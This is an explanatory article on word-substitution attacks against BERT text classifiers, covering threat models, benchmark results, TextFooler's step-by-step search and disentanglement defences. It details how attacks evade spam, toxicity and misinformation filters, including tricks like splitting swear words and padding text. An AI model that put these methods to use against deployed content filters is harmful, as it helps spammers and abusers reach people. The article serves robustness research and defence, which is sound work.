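# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and disentangled representations as a defence

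## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and disentangled representations

A text classifier assigns texts to fixed categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews. A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, even though a human reader would still give the original answer. One family of defences trains the classifier to split its internal representation of a text into a part that stays the same under such substitutions and a part that changes, and to classify the text using only the first part. Researchers call this splitting disentanglement. These defences also include other measures, such as extra training texts or layers that add noise, so a fall in successful attacks does not by itself show that the split caused it.

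### From words to a label

Most experiments on these defences use BERT, a language model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a classification marker in front of them. In the base version, each token receives a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position, and twelve layers then update these vectors. In every layer, each token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens, so by the last layer the vector for "bank" is different in a text about rivers and a text about loans.

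The classification marker goes through the same layers, and its final vector represents the whole text. An output layer multiplies that vector by a table of weights with one row per label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier chooses the most probable label. With four labels, the output layer has only 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights out of the model's 110 million parameters, so the model does almost all the work of telling texts apart before the output layer, when it computes the vector.

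Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. They first trained it on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence followed another, then fine-tuned all its parameters on labelled examples of each task. They note that the vector for the [CLS] marker is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Afterwards, its contents depend heavily on what helped to predict the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, cites evidence that this vector also discards useful context carried by other tokens and earlier layers. A defence that starts from this vector can separate only the information that remains in it.

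### Adversarial texts

In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "A charming film with a clever script" as positive. An attacker replaces "film" with "flick" and "script" with "screenplay", and the classifier now labels the review as negative. The altered review is an adversarial text, and the classifier under attack is the victim model.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put the idea into two conditions. Write F(X) for the label that the victim model gives to a text X, and Sim for a score between 0 and 1 that measures how similar two texts are. A changed text X′ is a valid adversarial example if

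F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where ε is the lowest similarity that the attacker accepts. The second condition rules out cheating. Replacing "charming" with "tedious" would also change the label, but then the new label would be right. Jin and colleagues want more from an attack than the formula demands: people should still give the text its old label, and it should read naturally. An automatic similarity score only approximates these wishes.

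Adversarial examples first became prominent with images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Words are discrete, so every substitution is visible to a reader, and the attacker can only hope that the reader finds it unimportant.

### Four measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the victim model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to change each answer. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong:

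attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

The fourth measurement is the number of queries, or requests to the victim model for its output on a text. Papers report the average per attacked text. An attack that needs more queries takes more work.

*Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical case, in which TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program of Jin and colleagues, was run against an undefended BERT on AG News, a set of news items. The attack reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 18.0%, so it succeeded on (94.8 − 18.0) / 94.8 = 81.0% of the items BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler used an average of 336 queries per item.

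An attack's success rate should be reported with accuracy before and under attack, because it can mislead when clean accuracy changes too. In the same experiments, Xu and colleagues attacked a defended model, InfoBERT, on short film reviews with TextBugger, which mixes misspellings and word changes. The attack succeeded slightly less often against InfoBERT (61.1%) than against plain BERT (62.7%). But InfoBERT classified fewer reviews correctly under attack (26.6%, compared with 31.3%) because its clean accuracy was only 68.4%, compared with 83.9% for plain BERT.

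Reported results differ between papers even for an undefended model. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduces BERT's accuracy on AG News to 12.5%, an attack success rate of 86.7%. *Subspace Defense* (2024), a paper on another defence, reports an accuracy of 14.7% and a success rate of 84.5% for the same attack, model and dataset. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from the experimental set-up alone.

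### The test sets

Five English text datasets recur in this research. SST-2 (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and MR (Movie Reviews) consist of short texts from film reviews, while IMDB contains full reviews from the Internet Movie Database. AG News pairs the title of a news article with its description, and the classifier must label each pair as world news, sports, business, or science and technology. Each example in SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) contains two sentences, and the classifier must label the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither.

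The accuracies in the table are for undefended BERT attacked with TextFooler. Those for SNLI come from *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2022), and the others come from Xu and colleagues. Where papers give different average lengths, the table shows the range.

| Test set | Task | Labels | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
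|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of short review texts | 2 | 8–17 | 91.6% | 5.6% | 93.9% |
| MR | Sentiment of review sentences | 2 | 19–20 | 83.9% | 8.7% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of full reviews | 2 | 215–238 | 92.2% | 1.2% | 98.7% |
| AG News | Topic of news items | 4 | 39–43 | 94.8% | 18.0% | 81.0% |
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 3 | 8–11 | 89.1% | 1.7% | 98.1% |

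The wide range for SST-2 probably arises because its training set includes sentence fragments. Long texts give an attacker more words to work with, but the SNLI result shows that short texts are vulnerable too. Attacks sometimes change more than a few words. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, TextFooler altered about 6% of the words in an IMDB review (roughly thirteen words) and 22% of those in an AG News item (roughly nine).

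### Robust and non-robust features

The disentangling defences rest on an explanation from image recognition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers use patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the image can flip. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a pattern that no person would notice can be as useful to the classifier as a tail or a pair of ears.

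Their definitions apply to a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the permitted change to each input that lowers y·f(x) the most. A non-robust feature is useful on unmodified data, but the average of y·f(x) falls below zero under attack.

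A toy example shows how this applies to text. Suppose that every review contains either "film" or "flick", that 60% of positive reviews have "film", and that 60% of negative ones have "flick". Let f be +1 for "film" and −1 for "flick". With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the average of y·f(x) is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the feature is useful. An attacker who is allowed to swap the two words can make y·f(x) equal to −1 for every review, so that the feature always indicates the wrong label.

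Non-robust features in this sense predict the label, so a classifier that ignores them loses information about unmodified texts. Removing everything irrelevant to the label therefore does not remove these features. A separate measurement is needed to show whether the parts that a defence learns match the hypothesis.

Ilyas and colleagues supported the claim with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They assigned each training photograph a new class at random and altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class. To a human, the pictures simply looked mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that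 the visible content of the pictures was consistently matched with the wrong class. The classifier still got 43.7% right, which it could only have learned to do from the slight alterations.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training against worst-case changes computed during the training itself. They rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features this network used still predicted the label. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a classifier with considerable robustness. This suggests a possible defence, since filtering features out of the representation might help too.

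Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the construction with three further training methods that do not use labels. On the worst of the four methods, pictures with only non-robust features gave 31% of the performance of normal CIFAR-10 pictures, and pictures with only robust features gave 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This does little to weaken the hypothesis for text classifiers, since fine-tuning uses labels and can pick up such shortcuts. They also found that classifiers trained on the supposedly robust pictures showed only limited robustness under AutoAttack, a stronger battery of attacks, which casts more doubt on the idea of a defence.

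Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes of adversarial examples, and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation has wide acceptance. They propose superposition, in which a representation holds more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so an attacker can change many of them slightly to produce a large error in one. This account may be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy networks on 100 artificial features, 70 of them non-robust by design. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly those 70. But Elimadi had made the non-robust features thirty times weaker than the others, which partly built in the result, and the networks were trained to reconstruct their inputs, not classify them.

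### Splitting a representation

Disentanglement means training a representation so that different kinds of information are held in separate parts that depend on each other as little as possible. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) used it to defend image classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*. Their network extracts a robust representation from a normal image and from its adversarial counterpart, and aligns the two. They hoped this would narrow the gap between clean accuracy and robustness that adversarial training leaves. Zhao and Mao applied the approach to text. They wrote that earlier work on robustness in text had not explored discarding non-robust features.

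To keep the parts separate, a method needs a measure of how much they depend on each other. The usual choice is mutual information, which states how much knowing one variable tells about another. For variables A and B it is

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of values. Let A and B each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If they are independent, each of the four pairs has probability 1/4, every logarithm is log 1 = 0, and the mutual information is zero. If B always equals A, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/2 each. With logarithms to base 2 the sum is then 1 bit, and knowing A settles B completely. If the two agree 80% of the time, the result is 0.28 bits.

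Zero mutual information between robust and non-robust features is an awkward target, because both kinds predict the label. If two features each match a two-valued label 80% of the time and make their errors independently, they agree with each other 68% of the time and share about 0.10 bits of mutual information, purely because both track the label. Features that predict the same label can still be independent, but only if their errors are related in a particular way.

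A low value also doesn't show which part is which, because the formula gives the same number when A and B are swapped. A more basic problem is that disentanglement from unlabelled data alone is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They showed that if two or more independent hidden factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to remix the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution of the factors stays the same.

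For example, suppose two independent variables are normally distributed with equal variance. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged, and the new coordinates are also independent, but each mixes both of the original variables. The data alone cannot be used to determine which pair of axes is the true one, so a representation learned only from the data must be entangled with respect to at least one pair.

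Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer follow-up, reports that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

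The theorem does not rule out methods that use outside information, and a disentangling defence needs some signal to distinguish the robust part of the representation from the other part. Zhao and Mao cite the result as their reason for using two sets of labels. The ordinary task label trains one part, and a label marking each text as natural or adversarial trains the other. Xu and colleagues also train the first part on the task label, but they train the second to help reconstruct the input once the label is known.

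## Defining the threat model: what the attacker knows and may change

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows about the victim model, which changes to a text the attacker may make, how many queries the attacker may send, and which wrong answer the attacker wants. Jin and colleagues report an 86.7% success rate for TextFooler against BERT on AG News, for an attacker who sees the probability that BERT gives to each label, can pick from up to 50 replacements for each word, and can send as many queries as the search requires. The same model would look safer against an attacker with fewer powers.

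### Access to the victim model

*Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts attacks into four groups by what the attacker can see:

- gradient-based attacks use the model's parameters to calculate how a small change in each word's vector would change the output;
- score-based attacks use the output probabilities;
- decision-based attacks use only the final label;
- blind attacks use no output from the victim model.

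TextFooler is a score-based attack. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit texts and see the label and confidence scores.

Searching for effective substitutions is easier when the attacker can see the classifier's probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 98% probability of being positive, and replacing "film" with "flick" lowers this to 81%. The label is still positive, but the attacker now knows that the swap helped and can keep it while trying others. An attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing from the same query. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a paper on attacking misinformation detectors, notes that attacks with access to probabilities often need fewer queries for this reason.

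Hiding a model's probabilities does not reliably protect it. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) tested undefended classifiers against PWWS, a score-based attack, and HLA, which uses only the predicted labels. On IMDB, the accuracy of a convolutional network (an older and simpler design than BERT) fell to 0.6% under PWWS and 17.7% under HLA. On restaurant and shop reviews with five possible ratings, it fell to 1.1% under both attacks.

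A blind attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and hope the resulting texts also fool the real target. How well this works depends heavily on the task. When Jin and colleagues collected IMDB reviews that fooled BERT, two other classifiers still got 84% and 85% of them right. With SNLI sentence pairs, two other models got only 58% and 55% right.

### Candidate sets

The candidate set of a word contains everything the attack may put in its place. Attacks usually build it from one of four sources.

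TextFooler uses counter-fitted word vectors. Ordinary word vectors put "good" close to "bad" because they occur in similar contexts. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors so that synonyms move together and antonyms move apart. TextFooler then takes the 50 nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Yang and colleagues follow a stricter definition from earlier defence papers, which allows at most 8 words, all within a distance of 0.5.

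The PWWS attack looks up synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Another database, HowNet, breaks each sense into minimal units of meaning called sememes, and the PSO attack treats words with the same sememes as interchangeable.

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE get candidate substitutes from a masked language model such as BERT. The attack can hide the original word and use the model's predictions for the gap, or leave the word visible and use the model's most probable alternatives. These substitutes fit the surrounding sentence but may not mean the same as the original word. For example, both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit in "The film was ___".

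A threat model should also state whether the defender knows the candidate sets. Yang and colleagues train their classifier to give similar vectors to exactly the words their definition allows the attacker to swap. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares defences. Li, Xu and colleagues object that nobody can dictate a word list to a real attacker, and they gave no defence access to the lists the attacks used.

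### Constraints and the query budget

Most attacks filter the candidates further. TextFooler leaves function words such as "the" and "when" alone and requires a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original. It also uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn the passage into a vector before and after the swap, and rejects the swap if the two vectors are not similar enough. When Jin and colleagues removed this similarity check, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%.

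Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, group the rules on what an attacker may change into four kinds. An attacker may have to preserve the meaning, avoid grammatical errors, keep most of the characters unchanged, or produce a text that no reader would suspect was altered. The attacker's purpose determines which of these apply. For example, someone trying to get an essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar.

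Li and colleagues set four numerical limits for their comparison. The sentence similarity must be at least 0.84, each word has at most 50 candidate replacements, and the attacker may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% of those in an IMDB review. The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words. They chose the limits on candidates and changed words by finding the point beyond which a looser limit hardly made the attacks stronger. That procedure is little guide to how much change a reader would accept, and the 30% limit allows 13 changed words in a 44-word news item.

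The query limit leaves ample room for some attacks but tightly restricts others. It allows 2,200 queries for a 44-word news item, while TextFooler needed an average of 317 against an undefended BERT. Genetic attacks, which generate and recombine many altered texts, need far more. Morris and colleagues counted about 3,200 queries per text for one such attack on MR, where the limit for a typical 20-word sentence would be 1,000.

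### The formal model and the size of the search

Let X = (x₁, …, x_L) be a text of L words with the true label y, and let f be a victim model that classifies it correctly. Write C(xᵢ) for the candidate set of the i-th word together with the word itself. The attacker may use any text in the set

A(X) = { X′ : x′ᵢ ∈ C(xᵢ) for every i, d(X, X′) ≤ ρL, Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε },

where d(X, X′) is the number of positions at which the two texts differ, ρ is the largest share of words that the attacker may change, and Sim and ε are, as before, the similarity score and its lower limit. The attack succeeds if it finds a text X′ in A(X) with f(X′) ≠ y after at most Q queries. In the score-based setting each query returns the probabilities for X′, and in the decision-based setting it returns only f(X′). The core of this definition follows Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, and the limits on similarity and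 queries follow Li and colleagues.

The set A(X) grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. Take a text with 8 replaceable words and 10 candidates for each. Every word has 11 options, because it can also stay as it is, so there are

11⁸ = 214,358,881

possible texts, including the original. At 1,000 queries per second, trying them all would take about two and a half days. With 50 candidates per word, as in TextFooler, the number rises to 51⁸, or about 46 trillion. A cap on changes shrinks the set considerably. If the attacker may change at most 3 of the 8 words, the count with 10 candidates is

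1 + 8·10 + 28·10² + 56·10³ = 58,881,

where 8, 28 and 56 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two or three words. The similarity condition removes further texts.

Attacks therefore examine only a tiny part of the set, typically by changing one word at a time. When an attack fails, a text that fools the model may still exist, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the accuracy against a perfect search. Certified defences instead establish that no text in the set changes the model's answer. Ye and colleagues certified a version of BERT on 87.35% of IMDB reviews, with every word open to change. The guarantee covers only substitutions from their own synonym table, which contains words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

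The condition f(X′) ≠ y also counts every wrong answer as an equal success for the attacker. An attacker in practice usually wants one particular error, such as a fake news article being classified as real. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make a classifier label a real article as fake, but making it label a fake article as real was much harder. An average over both directions therefore overstates how often someone spreading fake news would succeed.

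### Do the substitutions keep the meaning?

The definition of A(X) relies on automatic checks that the original label is still correct. If these checks miss a substitution that changes the correct label, the attack success rate counts a correct prediction as a failure.

Jin and colleagues tested their own attack on 100 MR sentences and 100 SNLI pairs, with two native speakers completing each task. People gave the original and altered texts the same label in 92% of cases for MR and 85% for SNLI. On a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), the altered texts scored 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI.

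Morris and colleagues consider it too lenient to ask people whether two sentences are similar, since sentences that differ in a few words look similar even if they mean different things. They instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and a genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts. Judges distinguished altered MR sentences from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

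Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's settings until people on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the meaning survived. This required a similarity of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and they added the grammar checker as a filter. The success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Test set | Success rate, original settings | Success rate, strict settings |
|---|---|---|
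| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs from varied sources) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word similarity threshold mattered most. Without it, success rates on the five datasets rose again to between 53% and 87%. The search method mattered much less than the constraints. In a separate comparison on MR, Morris and colleagues combined each search method with each set of constraints. Genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time under the loose constraints and 12.0% under the strict ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler's search. Papers can also report different constraints for the same attack. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.

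Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet to sort the 26,600 word substitutions in 4,140 AG News texts with which PWWS had fooled BERT. Only about 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75% were synonyms of a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would keep the meaning, but "urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend". Most of the remaining substitutions were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense.

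They also examined sets of 30 candidate replacements from the other common sources for the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News items. The table shows the average number of words of each type in a set.

| Source of the candidates | Synonyms, same sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
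| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The usual filters do not fix this. Word-vector similarity distinguished same-sense synonyms almost perfectly from antonyms but poorly from synonyms of another sense. It also tended to be higher for other forms of the same word than for true synonyms. The sentence encoder gave nearly the same scores whether Chiang and Lee inserted synonyms or antonyms. Chiang and Lee also tested the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had used, by putting an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form in each of 1,039 correct news items. The checker reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

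These findings make the low success rates under strict settings harder to interpret. A very high similarity threshold favours changes such as "film" to "films" and discards many real synonyms, so an attacker who knows English well might do better than the strict version of TextFooler. But WordNet is a demanding standard. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the words in the last column, and some may be harmless in context. A news item about football can also contain several clumsy substitutions and still be obviously about sport.

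Human readers have to judge whether an altered text keeps its label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people altered and original reviews of at most 50 words. The altered texts came from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the expected label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They thought 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals were the work of a computer. The results differed widely between attacks, six of which are in the table.

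| Attack | Source of candidates | Expected label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

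Guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy, so BAE and CLARE often destroyed the sentiment they were meant to preserve. TextFooler's texts looked odd to most readers, but people misjudged their sentiment only about three percentage points more often than that of the originals. Changed labels can therefore explain only a small part of TextFooler's success on short reviews.

Other evidence points to the same unevenness. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), human annotators found that a synonym swap kept the sentiment of 85% of original texts, but only 71% of texts that the method had first altered to make them vulnerable. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues cite an attack that changed the meaning in 56.5% of cases by its own developers' count, and they study single-character changes instead.

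Whether a substitution changes the correct label depends on the task as well as on how much the meaning changes. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a sentence mentions a kid with a red hat who is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, although replacing "kid" with "girl" would hardly matter in a film review. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label if the task is to determine when the text was written.

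### Attackers who need only a readable text

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject much of the concern with imperceptibility where security is at stake. Someone who wants to post an insult needs it to get past the filter and the target to understand it, but doesn't need anyone to believe the text is unaltered. In one of their examples, PWWS turned a vulgar sentence into gibberish about a "wassailer" that no longer offends anyone. A real attacker would instead put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end.

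They built an attack called ROCKET from such tricks. To use it, an attacker needs only the filter's decisions and no knowledge of language technology. The table compares it with two word-substitution attacks on detectors for hateful tweets, spam emails and sensitive information in company emails. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Attack | Hateful tweets | Spam emails | Sensitive information |
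|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% (78) | 0.2% (962) | 23.9% (95) |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% (139) | 2.2% (4,336) | 90.3% (141) |
| ROCKET | 72.4% (19) | 1.1% (60) | 84.5% (21) |

TextFooler's success rates against spam filters are far below those on film reviews. Part of the gap may come from the setting, since Chen and colleagues argue for tests in which the attacker sees only the classifier's decisions. Still, a high success rate on film reviews clearly does not carry over to a spam filter.

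The appropriate standard depends on the experiment's purpose. If the aim is to find out whether a classifier makes mistakes, the correct label must survive. That standard suits most tests of disentangling defences. For abuse, it is enough that the insult remains readable. Morris and colleagues mention a case in which people who download an illegal copy of a document know that someone has altered it and do not mind. For fraud, by contrast, Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a phishing email with awkward wording arouses suspicion and fails even if it passes the filter. Chen and colleagues agree that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

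### How well the assumptions fit deployed filters

Spammers, fraudsters and people who post abuse have reason to attack text classifiers. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), for example, presents attacks that make a toxicity detector rate a comment as benign while keeping its abusive language. Such attackers can rarely query the classifier repeatedly and see its confidence scores, as TextFooler requires.

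Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested three messaging apps and three online services that filter spam. The apps show only whether they have flagged a message. One service returns "spam" or "ham" (a legitimate message), and the other two return whole-number scores from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 6. On such a coarse scale, many single-word changes would leave the score unchanged, so an attack that ranks words by small changes in probability would have little information to use.

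Attackers also have difficulty making large numbers of queries. *CAMOUFLAGE* points out that commercial misinformation detectors limit the rate of requests and charge for each one. Mobile networks also look for high volumes of messages and for similar ones, and a word-substitution attack produces hundreds of near-copies of one text. Salman and colleagues registered a new SIM card so that the sender's history would not affect their results. An attacker can likewise install an app and send test messages to their own phone, but this is slow, and each message yields only a yes or a no.

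Newer work assumes much less access. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities In Black-box NLP Pipelines* (2026) allows the attacker 10 queries with yes-or-no answers and has language models rewrite the text instead of swapping single words. *Q-FAKER* (2025) constructs its texts without querying the victim model. Its tests cover disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information.

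It still makes sense to assume generous access when testing a defence. A model that withstands an attacker who sees its probabilities and can make thousands of queries should also withstand one with less access, unless the defence works only by making the probabilities uninformative. The assumption is sometimes realistic. Salman and colleagues also tested spam classifiers that anyone can download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a company uses such a model unchanged, an attacker can run a copy with full access to its gradients and no limit on queries.

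Restricting the attacker to whole-word substitutions makes it weaker than real attackers such as spammers, who can also misspell words or replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. When Salman and colleagues trained classifiers on altered messages, the protection carried over almost completely to similar alterations but much less to lookalike letters.

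## Running the attacks: how substitutions are found

Every word-substitution attack must choose which words in a text to replace and what to replace them with. Trying every combination is rarely feasible, so published attacks use shortcuts. Anyone testing their own classifier needs to understand these shortcuts, because an attack with a poor search can fail even when the classifier is vulnerable.

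In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) divide an attack into two steps. The attack first narrows the possible texts to an acceptable set, then searches that set for a text that fools the model.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler first submits the unmodified text and records the probability of the true label. It then deletes one word at a time and submits each shortened text. If F_Y(X) is the probability that the victim model gives to the true label Y, the importance of the word wᵢ is

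I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With two labels, this doubles the score. For example, if deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.4, the word scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

TextFooler sorts the words by importance, removes function words and works down the list. For each word, it collects candidate substitutes, filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity, and submits the text to the victim model with each remaining candidate in turn.

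If any of these texts changes the classifier's prediction, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the true label's probability the most and moves on to the next word. If no candidate lowers the probability, it leaves the word unchanged. The attack fails if the list runs out before the prediction changes. TextFooler never returns to an earlier word, so it can miss substitutions that only work in combination.

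Jin and colleagues describe the similarity check in two ways. In their prose, the check compares each new text with the original, but in their pseudocode, it compares each new text with the current version, which may already contain several substitutions. Small changes can add up if each text only has to resemble the one before it, so a tester should check which comparison a program uses.

The attack is much weaker without the ranking. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, keeping the share of changed words and the rest of the procedure the same, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. BERT's answers therefore depend heavily on a few words, which the deletion test identifies.

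The number of queries grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for an MR sentence of 20 words and 1,134 for an IMDB review of 215 words. Fake news articles, with an average of 885 words, took 4,403.

### A worked example

Zhao and Mao give an example of a TextFooler attack on a 22-word sentence from SST-2. The sentence begins "the most hopelessly monotonous film of the year" and says the film is noteworthy only for the gimmick of being a single take. BERT classified the sentence as negative with probability 1.00. TextFooler changed the beginning to "the most lethally fanfare film of the year", and BERT then classified the sentence as positive with probability 0.70.

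The table shows how such a search could proceed. Only the first and last probabilities follow from the published example. The other probabilities and the rejected candidates are illustrative.

| Query | Change to the sentence | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 |
| 2–23 | Delete "hopelessly" | 0.72 |
| | Delete "monotonous" | 0.85 |
| | Delete "gimmick" | 0.96 |
| | Delete any other single word | 0.97 or more |
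| 24 | "hopelessly" → "desperately" | 0.98 |
| 25 | "hopelessly" → "irretrievably" | 0.94 |
| 26 | "hopelessly" → "lethally" | 0.64 |
| 27 | Keep "lethally"; "monotonous" → "tedious" | 0.81 |
| 28 | Keep "lethally"; "monotonous" → "repetitive" | 0.66 |
| 29 | Keep "lethally"; "monotonous" → "fanfare" | 0.30 |

"Hopelessly" has the highest importance score, 1.00 − 0.72 = 0.28, so TextFooler starts there. None of the three candidates changes the predicted label, so TextFooler keeps "lethally", which lowers the probability of "negative" the most. Substituting "fanfare" then brings that probability below one half, and the search ends. A real search usually takes longer because more candidates pass the filters.

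The order in this trace is plausible. Zhao and Mao calculated how much each token contributed to BERT's original prediction and found that the prediction depended mostly on "hopeless".

Neither replacement is a synonym, so the filters failed. "Fanfare" is a noun, and the part-of-speech check should have rejected it as a substitute for an adjective. The program that assigns parts of speech may have labelled it an adjective because it comes directly before "film". The sentence encoder compares whole texts, and 20 of the 22 words were unchanged. The settings may also have contributed. Zhao and Mao used the defaults of *TextAttack* (2020), a free toolkit of published attacks, and these may include the lower of the two word-similarity thresholds reported for TextFooler.

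Most readers would probably still call the altered sentence negative, since its second half is unflattering. If so, BERT's new answer is a mistake, even though the attack changed the meaning. In another of Zhao and Mao's examples, "manages to be" became "management to worden". "Worden" is Dutch for "become", so the candidate list evidently included foreign words. Jin and colleagues report similar errors, such as "biking" becoming "motorcycle", which they attribute to "biking" being both a noun and a verb.

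Zhao and Mao's defended model still classified the altered film sentence as negative, with a probability of 1.00. But the attack had found that sentence using BERT's probabilities. To test a defended model, the attack has to search again using that model's own probabilities.

### PWWS

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. They wanted the order of replacement to reflect both how important a word is and how much damage its best substitute does.

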